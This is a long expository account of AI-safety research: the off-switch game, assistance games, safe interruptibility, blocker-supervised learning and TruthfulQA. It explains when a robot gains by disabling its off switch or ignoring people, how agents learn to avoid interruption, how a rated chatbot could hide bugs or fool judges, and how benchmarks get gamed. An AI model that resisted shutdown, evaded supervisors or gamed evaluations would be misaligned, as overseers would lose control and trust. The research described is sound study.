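- the probability of each next state, given the present one and both players' actions;
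- a set of possible goals, where θ stands for the human's actual goal;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. On every turn both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The robot also sees what the human did and updates its probabilities for θ. Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody has programmed either behaviour.

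Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally if it knows the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without remembering how it arrived at them.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

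If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each item is worth only 1. But a robot that saw two staples and assumed the human was acting as an expert would learn only that θ is below 0.5. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first items but gains 4.1 from the robot's production. The best way to teach this robot is therefore to act differently from an expert working alone.

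The paper also compared teaching with plain demonstration in a simulation. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were more rewarding than others. The robot inferred the rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, then acted alone from a random starting point. When demonstrating, the simulated human collected as much reward as possible. When teaching, it chose a route that balanced reward against how much the route would reveal to the robot.

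In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both of the good areas, and the robot learned a much better map of the rewards. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three of the paper's measures, including how much reward the robot later missed. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because many different rewards can lead to the same perfect route.

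No real people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn. The experiment therefore shows that teaching can help a great deal, but not that ordinary users would teach this way.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this research concerns a machine that someone wants to turn off. Russell liked to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody has given it an instinct for survival. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove this reason. (Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible machines dealt with a different problem, how interruptions affect what a machine learns.)

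The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, which in practice means disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's probabilities. A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average is never less than E[*U*] or 0, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

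For example, let *U* be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If *U* = +10 | If *U* = −10 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information about *U*. If shutdowns came at random, they would carry no such information, and waiting for one could never be better than the best of the robot's other two choices.

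The result depends on the human choosing well. Suppose they make the wrong choice with probability ε. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10ε, or 6 − 10ε. At ε = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better by ignoring the human.

The advantage of deferring to a human also depends on the robot being unsure. If the robot is certain that acting is worth +10, deferring to a perfect human is also worth 10 and offers no advantage. Any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler does not know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a button to stop the car.

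They also derived a general formula for how much a robot gains by deferring to the human when its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain is σ² times a measure of how strongly the human's decision responds to *U*, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore more valuable when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's decisions better track what is good for them.

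A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants has trouble picking a useful action to propose, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its reason to defer but made it less useful, and this loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Stated goals as evidence

People often tell a machine what to do instead of letting it watch them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to this case, proposing that a machine should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it.

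In their example, an engineer builds a robot to cross dirt and grass to a target. The engineer rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for walking on grass, but never thinks of lava. If the robot later comes to lava and takes its instructions literally, it has no reason to go round.

The proposed robot assumes that engineers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. It treats the probability that the engineer writes a particular reward as proportional to exp(β*G*), where *G* is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the training environment, by the engineer's true standards. That environment had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. The robot must therefore consider it quite possible that lava is terrible.

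Considering the possibility is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises its average reward across plausible reward functions, and can learn nothing more, behaves as if that average were the true reward. The researchers therefore also made their robot cautious. It sampled plausible reward functions and judged each step by the one under which that step looked worst.

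In simulations, a robot that took its reward literally often walked into lava, and the cautious robot largely avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The literal robot went to places that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious one looked for a place where both agreed. The problem was harder without a ready-made lava detector, especially when the robot first had to classify each patch of ground as one of the types it already knew.

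Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoided lava. They thought the robot should eventually ask its designer about unfamiliar things, which would bring the method closer to an assistance game. Other limitations were that the tests used simple grid maps and the method assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of measured features.

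### Errors in the machine's own model

Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the off-switch result may fail in the cases where people want an off switch. People want one in case they have built the machine wrongly, but the proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. The paper showed what can happen when those probabilities are wrong.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human advises.

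In one case in twenty, the machine is faulty, θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and the other cases cannot make up for it because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty machine is properly uncertain about θ but treats the minus sign as certain, so it calculates that carrying on is worth 54 and stopping is worth 0.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown command, the human can get an average result of 0.9. But this fails again if the machine finds a way to avoid situations where the human can give the command. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should rely on as little as possible, perhaps one small, verified component, rather than on all of the machine's beliefs being correct.

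One reply is that the machine should also be uncertain about its own programming. Carey answered that it would then have to consider everything that could matter, which no real computer can do. Designers will have to use approximations, which may leave out the error that matters. This is a good argument against relying on uncertainty alone, though being uncertain about some of its instructions still makes a machine safer.

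### A machine that has learned enough

A correctly programmed machine might also stop deferring to a person, because the more it learns about them, the less it gains by waiting for their decision.

The earlier example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, where *p* is at least one half. Acting at once has an expected value of 20*p* − 10, and deferring to a human who errs with probability ε has an expected value of 10*p* − 10ε. Deferring is better when ε is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the human error rate below which deferring is better falls from 40% to 1%.

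Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a further problem. In their game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Supporters of the approach can reply that people should sometimes want this. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the human is not, deferring would leave the human worse off, as it would the toddler in the car. A machine that knew someone's wishes perfectly could still learn from them if they knew some fact about the world that it did not. But these replies assume that the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. A machine that is 99% sure will overrule people for the same reason whether or not its confidence is justified, and people may find it hard to tell whether it is.

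*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) revisited the problem using a model in which the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not. The paper left open how much the results depend on the prior, which both players knew in its example but which real people and machines are unlikely to share.

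### The goals of irrational people

All of these methods need an account of how people turn their goals into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), proved that a machine cannot infer such an account from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, modelled a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how they go about getting it, including their biases and bad habits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, *p*(*R*) = π, which specifies what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann then assumed, in the machine's favour, that it already knew π completely.

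Even so, the machine cannot work out the person's reward function, *R*, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour. A person who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. More observation does not help, because the machine can already predict every move the person will make. Without further assumptions, whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, it does at least half as badly as it could under some possible reward function.

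Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe each pair of planner and reward. Three absurd explanations turned out to be about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
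- The person wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Worse, any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that is about as simple. A person with reward *R* and planner *p* behaves the same way as a person who wants the reverse of *R* and is mistaken in the reverse way. A machine that chose the simpler explanation could work against everything the person cared about.

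These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also thought that the sensible explanations were more complex than the absurd ones, but they offered arguments for this rather than a proof. One argument was that any full account of a person's biases must be very detailed. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Another was that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when asked again.

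Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the task was hopeless, since people guess each other's wishes all the time and often agree. They concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They called these "normative assumptions" and suggested building a few into machines. For example, a designer might assume that someone who expresses regret has probably made a mistake.

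An assistance game already contains an assumption of this kind, because the robot needs a theory of how the human plays. The theorem does not refute the approach, but it means somebody has to choose this theory and cannot use data about behaviour to check whether the choice was good.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examined what happens when a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour using a slightly wrong theory of that behaviour. For a very wide class of theories, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour, or in the machine's estimate of how much people value the future, can remove any guarantee that it infers the right goals. The method may still work well in many ordinary cases without that guarantee.

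### Learning from human ratings

While CHAI was developing assistance games, AI companies adopted a simpler way of learning what people want. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, that learns a reward function by having people compare pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour. Companies now use much the same method for chatbots and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two answers they prefer, a second program learns to predict these preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly.

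Ratings avoid some of the hardest parts of an assistance game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda for learning rewards from feedback, observed that an assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards. It also pointed out that the optimal solution prescribes how the person should behave, and real users will not comply. With ratings, nobody has to list the possible goals in advance, and the person only has to say which answer is better. This is probably a large part of why the method spread.

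Another obstacle was the amount of computation needed to solve assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needed exponentially less computation than before and did not require the human to be perfectly rational. But researchers could still solve only tiny games, with around ten possible goals or fewer.

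The case against ratings is that they reward a machine for pleasing its judges. If a person cannot see a bug in code, a chatbot may be rated as highly for hiding the bug as for fixing it. Developers also usually collect ratings one answer at a time, so a confident guess may score better than a question that would have led to a much better answer later. The machine in an assistance game has neither incentive, at least in principle, because its reward depends on the person's real goal and approval is only evidence about that goal.

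This advantage depends on the machine having a good model of how people give approval. A machine that assumed people never miss a bug would treat their approval as proof that there were no bugs, so it too could do well by hiding its mistakes.

### AssistanceZero

Until 2025, the main argument for training on human ratings was that it worked on large problems and assistance games did not. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues then solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). The Berkeley team included Russell and Dragan, and a grant to CHAI helped fund the work.

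The game took place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person had a plan of a house, and the assistant could see what the person built but not the plan. They both gained a point for each correct change to the blocks and lost a point for each wrong one.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, almost every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

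Their own program, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict the finished house and the person's next move. The program then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did for chess and Go, and uses the predictions to score them.

To train the assistant, the team needed a simulated person for it to build with, which made the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann had described a practical one. Simulated people who pursued the plan with near-perfect efficiency finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these efficient partners were the least helpful. The best simulated person combined some planning with imitation of real players, whom the team had recorded in 18 building sessions.

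The researchers compared AssistanceZero with a program they had trained to imitate a skilled human assistant. They tested both with the simulated person, then with 16 real participants, who each built the same house several times with different help.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
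|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Skilled person | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it would work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

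This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a problem of some size. It is weaker evidence that they work better than learning from ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a system trained on ratings. They explained that raters would find it hard to judge a single move in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, and that imitation alone often does nearly as well in language models. They measured the assistant's helpfulness, but not whether it would accept a shutdown or deceive anyone, so the argument for safety still rests mostly on theory.

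The team proposed using the same approach for chatbots. The messages would be the moves in the game, one language model would play a person with a task in mind, and another would know the task and judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. A programming assistant could face tests the user never saw, which would give it a reason to fix bugs the user missed. The chatbot would probably gain more from asking questions and less from flattery. But it might learn to fool the judge instead of the user, and the simulated users would have to resemble real ones much more closely than building a small house requires.

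### A robot that nobody can correct

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a simple case in which a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot be corrected, even though its programming has no errors.

A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B, and the robot has to infer which. The person's next block has to go at the side for A, but can go either at the side or on top for B. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts by giving A a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot raises the probability of A to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is one third. B is still more likely, so the robot completes B. A block on top would have made the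 robot certain of B, so neither move leads to A.

A robot that expects the person to be teaching it does better. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, in a certain class of games, one round of such reasoning finds the best strategy for the whole game. In general, finding the best strategy still takes far too much computing.

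Earlier critics worried that a robot like this would misread people who were not trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. This seems right for their example, but in a more complex setting, a robot that treats every careless action as a message could be hard to work with.

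Other researchers use assistance games as a starting point for broader theories. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is about AI systems that act on their own initiative for a particular person. It proposes that such a system should stay uncertain about the person's condition and view of the situation as well as their preferences, and should keep open the channels for the person to correct, redirect or stop it.

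### Russell's view in October 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

Russell added that he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, according to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He thought it had led people to believe that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. Giving a machine a fixed goal had worked in the laboratory, where people could foresee most of the consequences because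 a robot could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor. A fixed goal becomes dangerous when a system can do much more in the outside world.

This is close to what Russell had argued since CHAI began, although the headline makes it sound like a retreat. An assistance game does not require a machine to know a person's goal exactly, and the off-switch result depends on the machine not knowing it. Russell mainly gave up the word. The objections of Carey and of Armstrong and Mindermann are harder to dismiss, because a machine that will never know exactly what people want still needs a sound way to judge how much it does not know.

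## Oxford's research on safe and truthful AI systems, 2015–2021

The technical researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford worked on several separate ideas, while Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed one main idea. FHI had come to AI through philosophy, and in 2017 its main funder still doubted its knowledge of machine learning. Its researchers partly made up for this by working with others, including co-authors at Google DeepMind, Stanford and OpenAI on their best-known technical papers. The earlier of these papers contained proofs about simple learning systems, and the later ones reported experiments on video games and language models.

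### Machines that people can interrupt

In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute announced that Oxford academics were "teaming up with DeepMind" to make AI safer. The collaboration produced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong presented in New York that June. The paper is about the behaviour a machine learns when people repeatedly stop it during training, a different problem from the one in Berkeley's off-switch game.

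In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing a box in from outside, which matters more to its owners. But half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. The shutdowns teach the robot to stay in and sort boxes, even though the rewards correctly reflect its owners' priorities.

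Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's own behaviour rather than as something that happens to it. Let π be the machine's ordinary policy and π_INT the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. Let *I* be 1 if an operator has pressed the stop button and 0 if not, and let θ be the probability that a press takes effect. The machine takes action *a* with probability θ*I* × π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*).

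A machine is safely interruptible if the policy it learns eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without further interruptions. This has to hold whenever people interrupt the machine and whatever they make it do, provided that the probability that an interruption takes effect starts below 1 and rises towards 1 at a suitable rate. Otherwise, a machine that people always stopped in some situation would never learn what to do in it. A drawback is that interruptions must sometimes fail early in training.

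Some standard reinforcement learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and a new situation *s*′, they move the estimate towards a target. In the table, γ is the discount factor.

| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action |
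| Sarsa | *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action the machine actually takes next |
| Safe Sarsa | *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for an action drawn from the machine's own policy |

If an operator forces the machine's next action and the result is poor, Sarsa lowers the estimated value of the steps that led up to it. Q-learning ignores the forced action because its target is based on the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the calculation with one the machine might have chosen itself.

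They illustrated the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a machine that can get a reward of 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by going somewhere operators may stop it. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, going is worth 2 in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and staying is worth 1.8. If operators stop the machine at least half the time, going is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns to go there.

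Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent machine would resist being shut down, and it does show that a highly intelligent agent need not resist. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the one for Q-learning assumes that the machine can always return to any situation, so no mistake is irreversible.

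Other researchers extended the definition to groups of machines that learn together, and included interruption in a set of simple test problems for AI safety. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classed interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an AI that lets people correct their mistakes in making it. The proofs have been used less. Policy-search methods adjust a machine's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether they could make these methods safe to interrupt. AI companies later used methods of this kind to train chatbots on human ratings. Orseau and Armstrong also left open what to do about planned interruptions. A robot that people switch off at two every morning ought to put down what it is carrying first, but a machine that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to do so.

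### Learning without a single disaster

A safely interruptible machine may still make many mistakes while it learns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a machine could learn a task without making a single disastrous mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this, because the machine has to try a disastrous action, or a similar one, to learn that it is bad. FHI and the Future of Life Institute funded the study.

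In their scheme, a person sees each of the machine's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be disastrous, the person blocks it, substitutes a safe one, and penalises the machine. The researchers then train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. Once the Blocker is reliable enough, it permanently replaces the person as the machine's supervisor. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.

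They tried this on three Atari games. Saunders and Sastry watched the play themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then supervised at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Atari games have no real disasters, so they picked an outcome in each game to count as one. All three could be avoided at the last moment, so the person watching did not have to be good at the game.

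| Game | Disaster | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No disasters |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without supervision, the machines caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. Blocking did not seem to stop them learning to play well.

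The researchers also tried penalising disasters without blocking them. This led to far fewer disasters than having no supervision, but they never stopped. In Pong, they continued because the machine forgot what it had learned. Once a machine has learned to keep away from the bottom of the screen, it no longer gets examples of what happens there, and further training gradually erases the lesson. Even after one machine had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. This is good evidence that a machine that is still learning may need supervision even after it has behaved well for a long time.

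Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the machine repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The first Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the machine learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because its training examples included nothing like it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and after retraining the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

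The larger problem was the amount of human work. Saunders and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the time a person needs to judge each observation, the number of observations per attempted disaster, and the number of attempted disasters needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But the machine soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and then attempted a disaster only about once in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been that rare from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

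A reliable Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the machine is safer. In the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, the machines of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, which would have taken a person at least a year to watch. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale. They suggested that the machine should look for disasters early on, or that a person should watch only when the machine was somewhere dangerous or unfamiliar.

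Robotics researchers adopted the idea of learning from a person's interventions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits Saunders and his co-authors with using it to train a machine without a catastrophe, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still cites them. Much of the later work aims to make training on real robots practical, a more modest goal than zero disasters. A person steps in when a robot is in danger or making no progress.

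Most of these systems still need a person to decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives that decision to a second program, which learns alongside the robot, chooses the correction and decides when to hand back control. The Blocker did much the same, but *UniIntervene++* keeps a person ready to take over, which seems wise given how the first Blocker failed at Road Runner.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

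K. Eric Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) examined the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be an agent with goals, which Vincent Müller had already questioned. Drexler, who was best known for his work on nanotechnology and had joined FHI in 2011, thought researchers had derived this assumption from idealised models of human decision-makers.

Drexler started from how people develop AI. Companies build systems to do particular jobs, such as translating text or recognising speech, and he called these jobs services. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and is finished. It would translate better if it knew a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology, perhaps more than any person does. But this knowledge would not give it a reason to acquire money or to prevent anyone from turning it off, because neither would improve the translation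 it was producing.

Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. This is usually seen as a reason to worry, because a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler pointed out that such a machine could also have a small goal with a time limit. Omohundro's hypothetical chess program, which robs banks to buy computing power, is dangerous only if its goal is open-ended.

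Drexler applied the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. AI research consists of tasks, and if AI can eventually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself. One set of services would design, train and test new ones, and people could inspect each product before releasing it. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services" because it would include developing any new service people wanted. It might include agents for particular jobs, but he thought a general agent able to transform itself would add nothing of compelling value.

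Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe. He expected services to help malicious people, make addictive products easier to build, and possibly help someone create a dangerous agent. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought services might be easier to control than agents, but remained concerned about misuse and about whether the systems would aim at outcomes that were good for most people.

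Another objection is that companies may have an economic reason to build agents even if services are safer. People who want to run a business or make money may not want to divide the work into bounded tasks and check each one. They would pay more for a system that could do the whole job without this supervision.

Many readers of the report had expected a separate AI system for each job, but companies trained large language models on enormous amounts of text and used the same model to translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler later acknowledged that this weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build, and that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still considered the services model a good description of how people were using AI, since a general model can do a narrow job.

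As of 2026, that defence covers only part of what AI does. Companies sell agents that work for hours or days and plan their own intermediate steps. Drexler was right that AI would speed up AI research before any machine had to rewrite its own code, and Sandberg credits him with anticipating many later developments. But Drexler seems to have underestimated how much people would want general agents. His report is now more useful as advice than as a forecast. Developers can still give an agent a limited task, restrict what it can access, and have other systems check its work, but they have to choose to do so.

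### TruthfulQA

A language model can also do harm just by answering questions. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, where people write many false things. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model gives it because that answer is likely in the training text. For example, a model may warn that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it has learned that claim from the text. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong, by contrast, has not learned its training text well enough.

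Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans at Oxford and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. The researchers produced 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They used this experience to write the other 380.

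An answer counted as truthful if it did not assert anything false. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always replying "No comment", so the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative. The best version of GPT-3, with instructions that encouraged it to be careful, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human benchmark came from one person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions at about two minutes each. Of that person's answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

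Most surprisingly, larger models were usually less truthful. The table gives the scores for four sizes of GPT-3 with the standard instructions. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

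The smallest model's advantage came partly from giving uninformative answers more often. It gave fewer answers that were both true and informative than the largest model did. But the share of answers that were informative and false, the kind most likely to mislead people, rose from 58.5% for the smallest model to 79.4% for the largest.

The researchers had chosen many questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so their results might have reflected a quirk of that model. To check, they tested a different family of models, which they had not used to select questions, and found the same trend. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference.

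Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would improve truthfulness less than training them differently, for example on human ratings. This held up fairly well, as newer models that companies had trained on ratings or given a web browser soon did better, and size began to help again among the largest of them. The finding that bigger models are less truthful therefore applied mostly to models trained only to imitate text.

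TruthfulQA became one of the standard tests of language models, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) still calls it the "de facto" benchmark for whether they repeat common falsehoods. Many people used a multiple-choice version, which takes much less work because nobody has to judge written answers. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford archive of results, has scores for 150 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

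The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a serious flaw because some of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer, similar in length and style where possible. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably did about as well on this version as a person would.

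The new version is better but still contains clues to the correct answers. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple program using features such as length, hedging and whether the answer opened with a negation could pick out the correct answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TruthfulQA's age has caused other problems. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of its questions online, where developers may collect them as training data. Across the dozen benchmarks they examined, questions found online tended to raise scores. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a model is truthful. Lin and colleagues had warned from the start that a high score would be little evidence of truthfulness on specialised subjects, in long texts or in extended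 conversations.

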